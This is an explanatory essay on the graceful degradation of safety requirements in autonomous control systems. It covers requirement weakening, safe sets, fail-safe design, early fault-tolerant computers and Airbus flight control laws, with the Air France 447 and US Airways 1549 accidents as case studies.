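# Graceful degradation of safety requirements in autonomous control systems

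## What does it mean to relax a safety requirement and stay in control?

An autonomous control system senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, drones, aircraft autopilots and underwater robots all use such systems. Engineers write safety requirements for them, which state precisely which behaviours are acceptable, such as never touching an obstacle or staying above a certain height. Sometimes a system cannot satisfy every requirement at once, because a part has failed, the road has turned slippery or two rules conflict. Graceful degradation means switching to a weaker requirement that the system can still meet, staying in control throughout, and returning to the full requirement when conditions allow. Control engineers and computer scientists have defined "weaker" and "can still meet" exactly, and most of the subject depends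 on these definitions.

Control works as a loop. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical driverless car into two subsystems. Perception software uses readings from cameras, radar, lidar and satellite positioning to estimate where the car is and what surrounds it. Planning and control software then computes a path and sends brake, throttle and steering commands to follow it. The car moves, the readings change and the cycle starts again. A system stays in control as long as this loop keeps running and its commands still affect the outcome.

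### Requirements as sets of behaviours

In this field, a behaviour is a record of how measured quantities change over time, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. A requirement sorts all possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable, so one can treat it as the set of acceptable behaviours.

Engineers often write such sets in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with words about time. "Always p" is true of a behaviour if p holds at every moment, and "eventually p" is true if p holds at least once. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take their examples from the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. "Always, the car's footprint overlaps no obstacle" is a safety requirement, and "eventually, the car reaches the checkpoint" is a goal.

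Plain "eventually" sets no deadline, so it is of little use for a machine that has seconds to react. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time windows and numerical thresholds. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) applies STL to an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Whenever the vehicle loses sight of the pipe, it must regain contact within 5 seconds, but in murky water the designers will accept 15. The 15-second requirement is weaker in the exact sense that it accepts a larger set of runs, which includes every run the 5-second requirement accepts. This gives the vehicle more choices, such as waiting or diving more slowly.

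If a requirement could be weakened without limit, it could end up accepting every behaviour, even that of a vehicle lying disabled on the seabed. Chu and Garlan therefore have the designers set a minimal requirement in advance, here the 15 seconds, and a system that does not meet this requirement counts as failed.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how narrowly a system passed or failed. STL defines a robustness value, which is positive when a behaviour satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. The size of the value is the distance from the threshold, measured at the worst moment in the window for "always" and at the best moment for "eventually". Suppose, in Chu and Garlan's example, that the thruster should always supply more than 100 newtons for the next second. It supplies 110 N at the start and 80 N a second later, so the robustness value is −20. If the threshold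 is lowered to 70 N, the same behaviour has a value of +10.

### Safe sets and forward invariance

Control engineers usually describe safety in terms of states instead of whole behaviours. The state of a car on a straight road is its speed and its distance from whatever is ahead. A safe set is the set of states that a safety requirement allows. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) represents it as all the states in which some function *h* is zero or greater. If the requirement is to keep a gap of at least 5 m, *h* is the gap in metres minus 5.

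A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. A marble rolling in a bowl with too little energy to reach the rim stays in the bowl, so those low-energy states form a forward invariant set. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found a test for this property that only needs to be checked at the edge of the set. If *h* is at least zero inside the set and equals zero at its edge, then *h* must not be falling anywhere on the edge. Current work still starts from forward invariance. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats it as a synonym for safety, and *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls forward invariance of the safe set the core aim of safety-critical control.

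A controller cannot always keep the system inside the states that a requirement allows. A car 6 m from a wall at 20 m/s satisfies "keep a gap of at least 5 m", but it will violate that requirement within a tenth of a second however hard it brakes. Ames and colleagues therefore choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and compute the smallest margin the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. The states where this margin is at least zero form a smaller set, and starting the manoeuvre from any state in that set keeps the system safe. For a car with speed *v*, gap *d* and maximum braking *b*, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), so the margin against contact is *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

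A requirement is infeasible when no available control action can satisfy it from the present state. Chu and Garlan's formal condition for relaxing a requirement is more cautious. It holds as soon as some possible behavior of the environment would defeat every response. A car following another too closely may therefore already meet the condition, even though nothing has gone wrong, because the driver ahead might brake hard.

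### A car that cannot keep its distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 28 m from a stationary obstacle, and its brakes act instantly. On a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. On a wet road it can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 40 m, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 28), or about 11 m/s.

| Requirement | Dry road (8 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
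|---|---|---|
| Keep a 5 m gap | Infeasible, 2 m short | Infeasible, 17 m short |
| Do not touch | Feasible, 3 m to spare | Infeasible, 12 m short |
| If you touch, do so at 11 m/s or less | Feasible | Feasible, barely |

Each row weakens the requirement in the row above it, so a car that never touches the obstacle also satisfies the last requirement. "Hit as slowly as possible" is strictly an objective, and it becomes a requirement once it specifies a maximum impact speed. Which requirements the car can meet also depends on timing. A second earlier, with 48 m of road left, the same car could have kept the full 5 m gap even in the wet.

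Suppose a controller's only instruction is to keep the 5 m gap. Controllers of the type that Ames and colleagues describe repeatedly solve a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands that satisfy the safety constraint, the one closest to what the car would otherwise have done. Once the engineer adds the real limit on the brakes, no command from this state satisfies the constraint, so the solver has nothing to send to the brakes. The car's next action then depends on the default a programmer wrote around the solver. Automatic synthesis, in which software derives a control strategy from a requirement, has the same limitation. As Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain, it yields either a strategy that works or evidence that none exists. That evidence is useful to a designer, but it gives the car no command to execute in the 1.4 seconds it has. The requirement alone also provides no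 reason to prefer full braking to full throttle, since both violate it.

The robustness value solves part of this problem. On the dry road, full braking leaves a gap of 3 m and scores −2, while driving straight into the obstacle scores −5, so a controller that maximises the value will brake. On the wet road, every run ends in contact. Because the recorded gap cannot fall below zero, the score is −5 whether the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s or at 20 m/s, even though the slower impact carries only 30 per cent of the energy. To distinguish the two, the designer has to write a requirement about the speed at contact.

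Regulators already write requirements with steps of this kind. UN Regulation 152 on automatic emergency braking, which appears in the consultation draft of the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, sets a maximum impact speed for each closing speed. A passenger car at its normal running weight must avoid hitting another car when the closing speed is 40 km/h or less. At 50 km/h it may hit the other car at no more than 25 km/h, and at 60 km/h at no more than 35 km/h. These limits apply on a flat, dry road with sound tyres and working brakes. Outside those conditions, such as on a wet road, the regulation sets no maximum impact speed, but the system still must not deactivate or "unreasonably switch the control strategy".

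### What the system gives up

People use "degradation" for different kinds of loss. A system may give up performance, meaning how well or how fast it does its job. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) gives the example of a combustion engine's limp-home mode, in which a car with a fault continues its trip at reduced speed. A system may also give up a whole function, as when electronic stability control shuts itself off and lights a warning lamp while the car drives on. In both cases, the set of states that count as safe stays the same.

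Reducing a safety margin leaves less room for error, even when the car still avoids a collision. With a margin of 3 m instead of 5 m, the dry-road car hits the obstacle if its brakes deliver less than 7.1 m/s² instead of the expected 8 m/s². The wet-road car gives up the safety rule itself, since its relaxed requirement permits a collision.

Control engineers generally prefer to give up performance before safety. Ames and colleagues show how to combine a performance goal and a safety constraint in one optimisation problem, which penalises missing the goal but never allows the constraint to be violated. In their cruise-control example, the car can depart from its chosen speed to keep the required following distance. This method works only while the safety constraint can be met, so it does not cover the wet-road case.

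Sometimes the designer can choose which kind of loss to accept. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe two pieces of guidance from Singapore's driving handbooks: leave one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and never cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line in a narrow lane, a driverless car cannot pass and obey both. It can pass with less than a metre of clearance, which reduces the safety margin, or cross the line, which breaks a rule. It can also obey both by waiting behind the parked vehicle, but this suspends the trip. Choosing between the metre and the line requires a priority order among rules, which the definition of weakening does not provide.

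### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-degraded

Engineers who design for broken components use a separate vocabulary, but not consistently. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found that some authors reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep working in full after a fault, while others include systems that keep only a core function for long enough to stop. They proposed stricter definitions based on whether the system remains safe, whether it still provides its function, and how well it does so.

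A system is fail-safe for a given combination of faults if it stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. It is fail-operational if it continues at nominal performance, and fail-degraded if it continues safely with reduced performance. It is fail-unsafe if it cannot stay safe.

Stolte and colleagues use a steer-by-wire example to show that the label depends on where one draws the system boundary. Two electric motors turn the wheels, with no mechanical link to the driver. If motor A develops a fault and stops exerting torque, motor A is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the vehicle requires, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply only part of it but enough to drive safely. Each label also applies only to a particular combination of faults, so overlooking one combination is enough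 to invalidate a claim about the whole system. They concede that knowing all the combinations is "challenging to say the least".

Graceful degradation covers more than "fail-degraded" operation. It includes responses to conditions that are not faults in the car, such as a wet road or a badly parked van. It also includes cases where the car can no longer meet every safety rule, whereas a fail-degraded system has lost performance but still meets them all. A car that can only choose its impact speed would be classed as "fail-unsafe", which is accurate but doesn't specify what its controller should aim for.

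Fail-safe design depends on having a harmless state to fail into. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the approach to late nineteenth-century railway signalling, where a broken wire or failed relay made the signal show "stop". A stationary train is usually safe. A driverless car has a rough equivalent in pulling over, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, because it needs forward motion to stay up and working controls to stay pointed in the right direction. Shutting down its flight controls would cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

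*Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) calls a function flight-critical if its loss might mean the loss of the aircraft. Airliner designers protect such functions with spare channels. Automatic landing, which is needed for only part of a flight, is typically single fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after any one component failure. Fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, are needed throughout and are typically double fail-operational. But spares can run out, and a single cause can disable all of them at once. Hitt and Mulcare regarded these common-mode failures as the dominant threat to safety-critical systems, ahead of hardware faults. An aircraft that has used up its redundancy cannot stop and wait for repair, so its designers have to decide beforehand which protections it can lose and still be flyable.

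## Where does graceful degradation come from?

Computer designers were planning for partial failure by the early 1960s. The Burroughs Corporation built a machine called the D825 for military command and control, which means monitoring and directing a large complex of people and equipment. *D825* (Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues, 1962) explains that users of such a system needed it to be available above all else, and could not let all of it stop even for preventive maintenance. They also wanted to run exercises and simulations on it, during which it had to keep some real capability, "although perhaps partially and temporarily degraded", and return quickly to full operation.

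That passage already describes both degradation and recovery, but for drills, not breakdowns. For breakdowns, Anderson and colleagues drew a stricter rule from the same need for availability. A part with no substitute must not do a job whose failure would compromise the system's primary functions.

### Identical parts and shared memory

Most designs of the day broke that rule. In a single computer, a fault in the processor or memory stopped everything. Some systems had two or three complete computers with one idle in reserve, but transferring work to it was too cumbersome when events needed constant monitoring. Adding some shared memory let the computers exchange data, but when one failed, whatever was in its private memory was lost. In other systems, one master computer controlled the rest, so they all stopped working if it failed.

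The D825 had several identical computers, and each could reach every memory module through an electronic switch spread across the modules. Input and output went through separate controllers that were not tied to any one computer. The operating system sat in the shared memory, and any computer could run it when needed and then return to other work. The operating system in effect served as the master computer, so the failure of one computer could not leave the system without a master.

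Identical modules also made redundancy cheap, because one extra computer could cover for any of the others. The extra computer could share the work until it was needed, which Anderson and colleagues called operating with "active spares". A machine built this way loses some capacity when a computer fails, but it can still perform every function.

The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted similar continuity for air traffic control and chose IBM's 9020. *An application-oriented multiprocessing system* (Keeley, 1967) described the goal as "fail-safe" computing around the clock. But an air traffic computer, unlike a railway signal, cannot make traffic safe by shutting down, so the 9020 was meant to be what Stolte and colleagues call fail-operational.

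IBM assembled the 9020 from modified units of its System/360 line. According to Crawford's *air traffic control*, a typical installation had three computers for the main calculations and three more for input and output. Two of each could handle the full workload at peak traffic.

When a computer overheated, lost power or got no response from a peripheral, an error-analysis program took over, collected data from registers and memory, and diagnosed the fault. Some faults, such as communication errors, often clear on their own, so the program might let the task restart. For a lasting fault, it rewrote the configuration registers of the machine's units and reset the units. After the reset, the failed unit was marked offline and a standby unit was ready to take tasks in its place. Keeley explained that the faulty unit then joined a separate maintenance subsystem, where diagnostic programs could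 examine it.

After one such failure, the 9020 had lost only its reserve. A second failure among the main computers would leave only one, and peak traffic needed two, so the system would have to reduce its service. Operators could also use the reserve for other work. Crawford describes splitting off one computer of each kind to train new controllers on recorded data, which is close to what the D825's designers had in mind.

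### Measuring a partial failure

Engineers came to call such machines fail-soft or gracefully degrading. *Inexact Agreement* (Mahaney and Schneider, 1985) has "graceful degradation" in its subtitle, and by then the term had reached distributed computing, where many machines cooperate over a network.

Reliability is a poor measure of systems that degrade gracefully, because it gives the probability that a system works and doesn't show how well it works after a fault. In the late 1970s, John Meyer of the University of Michigan proposed a measure called performability, which gives the probability of each level of service that a system might deliver over some period.

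Suppose a machine has four identical computers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a mission, independently of the others. All four survive with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the loss of any one computer stops the machine, the other 34 per cent of missions end in total failure. If the surviving computers share the work instead, the machine ends 29 per cent of missions with three computers and 5 per cent with two, so it keeps at least half its capacity in 99.6 per cent of missions. Both designs have the same 66 per cent probability of full service, so comparing them on that measure alone would miss this difference. The 99.6 per cent figure assumes independent failures and would be lower if a single cause could disable several computers at once.

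### When the specification itself degrades

In these machines, a fault changed how much work the system could do but not the definition of a correct result. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) allowed a fault to change that definition too. Wing's list of publications dates a shorter version of the paper to August 1987.

Herlihy and Wing's method starts from a set of constraints that a program should ideally satisfy. Each subset of the constraints has its own specification, and stronger subsets give more restrictive specifications. While every constraint holds, the program meets its preferred specification. If a crash or a broken network link makes a constraint impossible to keep, the program drops to the specification for those that remain. This specification accepts additional behaviours, which Herlihy and Wing call "undesired but tolerated". The method is called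 a relaxation lattice because the specifications form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members have a nearest common member above them and another below.

One of their examples, as Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017), in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation*, retell it, is a queue of jobs shared by several printers. Ideally the jobs print in order of arrival. For a small worked case, split that ideal into two constraints:

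- **Order:** no printer takes a job while an older job has never been taken.
- **Once:** no job is taken twice.

Jobs A, B and C arrived in that order and are waiting. The table shows the number of possible sequences for the next three times a printer takes a job.

| Constraints that hold | What the printers may do | Possible sequences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and once | Take each job once, oldest first | 1 | A, B, C |
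| Order only | Repeat a job, but never skip one | 5 | A, A, B |
| Once only | Take the jobs in any order, without repeats | 6 | B, A, C |
| Neither | Take any submitted job, any number of times | 27 | C, C, A |

The printers can no longer guarantee the "once" constraint when the network splits in two. Information about which jobs have been taken can't pass between the halves, so both print job A. They can no longer guarantee the "order" constraint when one printer locks job A and then stalls. The next printer takes B, the oldest unlocked job, and if the first printer then releases A, A prints after B. When the network or the printer recovers, both constraints hold again and the queue returns to its preferred specification.

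The "once only" row matches what programmers call a bag. Gong and Wing (1990), in *A Library of Concurrent Objects and Their Proofs of Correctness*, formally state the rules for removing an item from a queue and from a bag. Removing an item *e* from a queue *q* requires *e* = first(*q*), and the queue afterwards must equal rest(*q*). Removing *e* from a bag *b* only requires that *e* is in *b*, and the bag afterwards must equal *b* without *e*. The bag's rule is weaker because every removal that obeys the queue's rule also obeys the bag's.

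The two middle rows have only the sequence A, B, C in common, so neither is weaker than the other. Which one the designer should prefer depends on the jobs. A duplicate does more harm than a wrong order if the jobs are payslips, but a wrong order does more harm if they are instructions that must follow one another.

The last row accepts 27 sequences, of which the two middle rows together accept only 10. The other 17 become possible only when both constraints are lost, so a designer who has checked that each loss is tolerable by itself still has to check the combination. Even under the last row, the printers may take only jobs that somebody submitted. If the designers will accept nothing weaker, that row is the minimal requirement in Chu and Garlan's sense.

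Giving up "order" altogether may be more than the fault requires. Lin and colleagues mention a milder rule, under which job *n* may print before job *n* − 1 but only after job *n* − 2. For three jobs, this reduces the six possible orders to three. With ten jobs waiting, however, the printers could still take jobs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 before job 2, because an odd-numbered job never has to wait for an even-numbered one. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit how many later jobs can overtake any one job.

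Programmers also relax queues when nothing has failed. *Relaxation for Efficient Asynchronous Queues* (Baldwin, Hausman and colleagues, 2025) weakens the ordering of a queue shared across a network to make it more efficient, though this doesn't improve the worst-case time for a single operation.

### How later work used the idea

Ten constraints have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, cited Herlihy and Wing's method as one that requires the designer to specify every failure mode and a response to it in advance. They considered this impractical for a system with hundreds or thousands of components. Lin and colleagues point out that the designer only has to consider the desirable subsets, which are usually far fewer. This helps when the constraints are a handful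 of properties of a queue, but less so when they are components that can fail in any combination.

Shelton and Koopman instead gave each software component a default behaviour that needs only its essential inputs, so all other inputs are optional. In their simulated elevator, a dispatcher program sends the drive controller the next floor to visit. If the dispatcher fails, the drive controller defaults to stopping at every floor, so nobody had to write a special response to that failure.

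They also proposed scoring a system by counting the combinations of working and failed components in which it still does its basic job, taking the base-2 logarithm of that count, and dividing by the number of components. A system that needs every component scores 0, and one that does something useful as long as any component works scores 1.

The seven-floor elevator has 91 components. Twelve of these, including the door motor and the emergency brake, must always work, and 64 are optional. The other 15 detect when the car has reached a floor. Each floor has its own sensor and a program that detects the car's arrival using a shared car-position sensor. If the position sensor works, each floor needs a working floor sensor, a working program or both, which gives 3⁷ combinations. If the position sensor has failed, all seven floor sensors must work, but the programs may be in any state, which gives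 2⁷ combinations. The optional components multiply the total of 2,315 combinations by 2⁶⁴. The resulting score is 0.83, compared with 0.77 without the seven programs.

These scores make the elevator look more robust than it is. A score of 0.83 means that it works in about one in 58,000 of all possible combinations, and 0.77 means about one in 524,000, so the programs helped much more than the 0.06 difference suggests. Any one of the twelve essential components can still stop the elevator by itself. Shelton and Koopman also assumed that a failed component goes silent. A sensor that keeps sending wrong readings is harder to deal with, because the controller has no immediate reason to ignore it. Under their assumptions, the elevator delivered every passenger in all the valid combinations they tested in simulation.

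In data storage, "degraded" can mean out of date. In *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (2007), Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues asked what a storage system should return when the servers holding the newest data are down. Returning the newest surviving version of each file can be wrong, because if one command changed two files together and the new version of one is missing, the user receives half of the change.

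Their main example is a collection of source code. Its Python package changed in February and April, its Perl package changed in January and March, and the March version of Perl is now unavailable. The strictest of their three specifications returns the whole collection as it was in February, a state that is old but did exist. A weaker one returns April's Python with January's Perl, which is more up to date, but the two versions were never current together, and April's Python might have a hidden dependency on March's Perl. The weakest specification can also leave out the effects of an earlier command that read both packages, so any statistics the command collected may no longer make sense.

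Zhou and colleagues measure the loss by the number of past commands that the returned state does not reflect. In an example with five commands, the strictest of the three specifications loses four, the next loses three and the weakest loses two. A weaker guarantee thus preserves more of the recent work but gives stranger results. Recovery is also harder if users keep writing to the system while it is degraded, because there may be two conflicting histories to merge when the missing versions come back.

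Lin and colleagues automated the construction of the degraded program. The designer supplies a working program, its original specification and a weaker one, in the same sense of "weaker" as for the underwater vehicle. The method then has two steps:

1. The algorithm adds behaviours. It starts with every extra state and move that the weaker safety rules permit. It then removes the states in which the program would get stuck and the moves that bring it no closer to its goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. The program's behaviour in its original states stays exactly as it was.
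2. A second algorithm adds recovery, so that after a fault the program reaches a state from which it can satisfy the weaker specification.

They extended the method to a series of increasingly severe faults, each paired with a weaker specification. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows quickly as inputs and outputs are added. Three one-bit inputs and an output with three possible values make 24 states. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so an engineer would first have to divide them into a finite number of steps.

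### Why a moving system cannot wait

Vehicle designers can also list acceptable requirements in advance, rank them by strength and set a minimum. Airliner flight controls step through a fixed series of modes, each with fewer protections than the last, while a controller that uses STL can adjust a number, such as a deadline.

A print queue, however, can stop for a minute without losing jobs, and the 9020 could reset a faulty unit and restart its task. Even Shelton and Koopman's elevator has an emergency brake that can hold it in the shaft. But a car keeps moving while its computers diagnose a fault. The car from the earlier example could stop on the dry road with 3 m to spare, a distance it covers in 0.15 seconds at 20 m/s. If its computers take longer than that to find a fault and start braking, "do not touch" becomes infeasible, even though nothing else has failed.

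In a relaxation lattice, the constraints that still hold determine the specification. In a car, speed and distance also matter, so braking a second earlier would have maintained the full gap on the wet road. The fault alone therefore doesn't determine which requirement the controller should aim for.

The period between the fault and the degraded mode also matters more for a car, because the car can crash during it. A program may pass through that period without harm, and only some of the kinds of recovery that Lin and colleagues allow keep safety properties in force while the program is recovering. A car also cannot go back to an earlier state, as a storage system can when it returns February's files. The car's designers have to leave room for the switch to the degraded mode. If switching takes up to half a second, a car at 20 m/s on the dry road needs up to 35 m to stop instead of 25 m.

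## What happens when an aircraft loses its flight protections?

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They can also limit those commands so that the pilot cannot stall the aircraft or overload its structure. Engineers call these limits flight protections. After certain failures, the computers drop some of the protections and use simpler rules.

After an Airbus A330 crashed, France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, described the aircraft's flight controls in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The pilot moves a sidestick, which sends electrical signals to three primary and two secondary computers. The computers calculate how far to move each control surface, such as the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. Airbus calls the rule for this calculation a control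 law.

### The Airbus and Boeing ladders

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a small angle, called the angle of attack. Lift grows with this angle up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, lift drops, and the aircraft sinks. This is called a stall, and the pilot recovers from it by lowering the nose.

In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the engines cannot sustain level flight at that angle of attack, the aircraft descends without stalling. In terms of safe sets, normal law makes the set of angles below the stall angle forward invariant for any stick input. It also limits pitch, bank, speed and load factor, which is lift divided by the aircraft's weight.

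The table shows the main steps on the A330.

| Law | What the stick commands | What the computers still prevent | Failures that can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor in pitch, rate of roll | Stall, overload, overspeed, excessive pitch and bank | None |
| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | Overload and excessive bank | A fault in one elevator or in the horizontal stabiliser |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor in pitch, aileron and spoiler positions in roll | Overload | Loss of two airspeed sources, or of both engines |
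| Direct | Positions of the surfaces | Nothing | Loss of all three inertial units or all primary computers |

Alternate law can also keep weaker forms of the speed protections, depending on what has failed. In alternate and direct law, a stall warning replaces the stall protection. A synthetic voice repeats "stall", followed by a cricket sound and a warning light.

Each step down to a lower control law allows flight paths that the law above ruled out, including stalls, so the computers' guarantee becomes weaker in the sense used for the underwater vehicle. The requirement that the whole aircraft must not stall stays the same, so the pilot takes over the protection that the computers no longer provide.

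Boeing's 777 has normal, secondary and direct modes. In normal mode, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing or pulling hard enough. In secondary mode, which follows failures such as the loss of air data, the primary computers still process the pilot's commands but no longer provide these protections. In direct mode, the commands bypass the primary computers and go straight to the electronics that move the surfaces. Dropping to secondary mode therefore removes a force that discouraged mistakes, rather than the hard limit that an Airbus loses when it drops to alternate law.

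### Why protections need trustworthy sensors

An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each feeding a separate speed calculation. The primary computers normally use the middle of the three values. If one differs too much from the other two, they reject it and average the remaining pair. If those two then disagree, there is no majority to show which is right, so the computers reject both and switch to alternate law 2.

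This comparison fails if ice blocks several probes at once and they agree on a wrong speed. The computers therefore also switch to alternate law 2 if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. Slowing the aircraft that quickly would take a force of about 1.6 times its weight, so a blocked probe is a much more likely explanation.

A stall protection that relies on a wrong speed can allow angles of attack that it is meant to prevent. At high speed an A330's wing approaches the stall at a smaller angle of attack, so the computers lower the stall warning threshold as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. When ice blocked the probes in the 2009 accident, falsely low speed readings raised the threshold to about 10°. In later test flights, Airbus pilots found that at about 10° the aircraft shook hard enough to deter them from increasing the angle.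 A stall protection that set its limit from the same false speeds would have allowed roughly that angle.

The autopilot has the same weakness. The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and closely related A340s. In seven of them, an autopilot came back on during the event, twice while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. In December 2010 the European regulator, EASA, told crews to leave the autopilot off until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds, because the autopilot might otherwise pitch the aircraft sharply.

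A protection that is switched on but no longer works can also mislead the crew. In November 2008 the crew of an XL Airways Germany A320 improvised a demonstration of its stall protection. The angle-of-attack sensors were stuck, so the protection could not act, and the crew lost control. Disabling a failed protection is safer than relying on it, provided the pilots know it is off.

### Air France 447

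On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 ft, with 228 people aboard. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the aircraft crashed less than four and a half minutes later.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
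|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft switches from normal to alternate law 2 |
| 5–8 s | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 11 s | The co-pilot who is not flying says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 ft per minute |
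| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard |

The aircraft remained flyable after the change of law, and its engines and control surfaces responded correctly throughout. The BEA simulated the first minute and found that if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying moved the stick almost from stop to stop to correct the roll, and also pulled back. The stick now moved the ailerons directly, as in direct law, but still commanded a load factor in pitch. The BEA suggested that difficulty in adapting to this combination might partly explain why he pulled so hard. The nose rose to 11° within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 ft per minute, losing speed.

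The other co-pilot read out the change to alternate law within about 20 seconds, but neither pilot said what it meant for the risk of a stall. The displays gave them little help. Several computers had detected the bad speed readings, but the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The message for alternate law included "PROT LOST" whichever version of the law was active, although the aircraft still had its load factor protection. Another message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

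The flight director, which displays two crossbars that show the pilot which way to steer, gave another wrong cue. The bars disappeared when the measured speeds differed and reappeared automatically when two of them matched. They then indicated a climb, first at 6,000 ft per minute and later at 1,400, and the second indication stayed on the display while the stall warning sounded. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow it.

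An aircraft in alternate law can also approach a stall without the usual feel in the stick. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder as the speed drops. In an A330 in alternate law, the computers adjust the elevators to keep the load factor constant, so the aircraft can slow down and eventually stall even if the pilot doesn't touch the stick.

That left the stall warning as the main defence. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the preceding 46 seconds, and the two short stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. The pilot flying may have shared the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which is true only in normal law. About 50 seconds into the long warning, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced thrust to idle, which is consistent with a fear of overspeed.

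Angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so the designers had made the computers ignore them below 60 knots to prevent false alarms. Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, as recovery required, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and it stopped. The BEA considered that it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

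A warning that replaces a protection has to work over a wider range of states than the protection did. Normal law keeps the aircraft out of a deep stall, so it hardly matters how the sensors behave in one. In alternate law the aircraft can enter one, and that is when the pilot most needs the warning.

### Other crews with the same failure

In all thirteen earlier cases the autopilot disconnected, and in twelve the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. Every aircraft remained within its normal flight limits. The crews held altitude to within about 1,000 ft, except in five cases where they chose to descend after a stall warning.

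The crews did not need a correct diagnosis to succeed. The BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four had not identified the problem. It also compared crews' accounts of seventeen events, two of which were among the thirteen. These crews noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with what else they could see. They seem to have stayed safe mainly because they kept the aircraft at a sensible attitude or descended.

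The BEA selected the thirteen cases because it had recordings and crew reports for them, so they do not give an accident rate. They show that the confusion on flight 447 was common. The sustained climb was much less common, though it had a partial precedent. After at least two probes iced over on a TAM A330 in 2003, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, one of them fully, and the nose rose to 13°. They pushed forward strongly when the stall warning sounded, and the altitude varied by less than 600 ft.

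### US Airways 1549

Four and a half months before the Air France accident, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, had a more obvious emergency but kept all its protections. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how the aircraft lost almost all thrust shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard got out, five with serious injuries.

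An airliner's engines also drive its electrical generators, so losing both can cut power to the flight computers. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity independently of the main engines. The NTSB (2010), the US accident investigation agency, found that this improved the outcome by keeping the aircraft in normal law, which includes stall protection. The crew had no checklist for losing both engines at low altitude and could not finish the checklist they did have.

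The same protection also limited the captain just before touchdown, when a pilot normally flares, raising the nose to slow the descent. Flaring increases the angle of attack. According to the trade publication AIN (2010), the investigators found that the captain had difficulty holding the intended airspeed. The aircraft was therefore already at a high angle of attack, which made it harder to flare and contributed to the hard touchdown and fuselage damage.

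*Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states more directly that the protection "inhibited the flare" as the captain pulled back. The aircraft touched down at about 125 knots, while its angle of attack rose from about 8° to 13°. Without the protection, the captain could have raised the nose further, and might have landed more softly or stalled just above the water.

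The NTSB (2010) recommended that Airbus operators teach pilots how stall protection can change the aircraft's pitch response. Pilots therefore need to understand what the computers are doing in normal law too, since the response to the stick can change even when the aircraft does not drop to another law.

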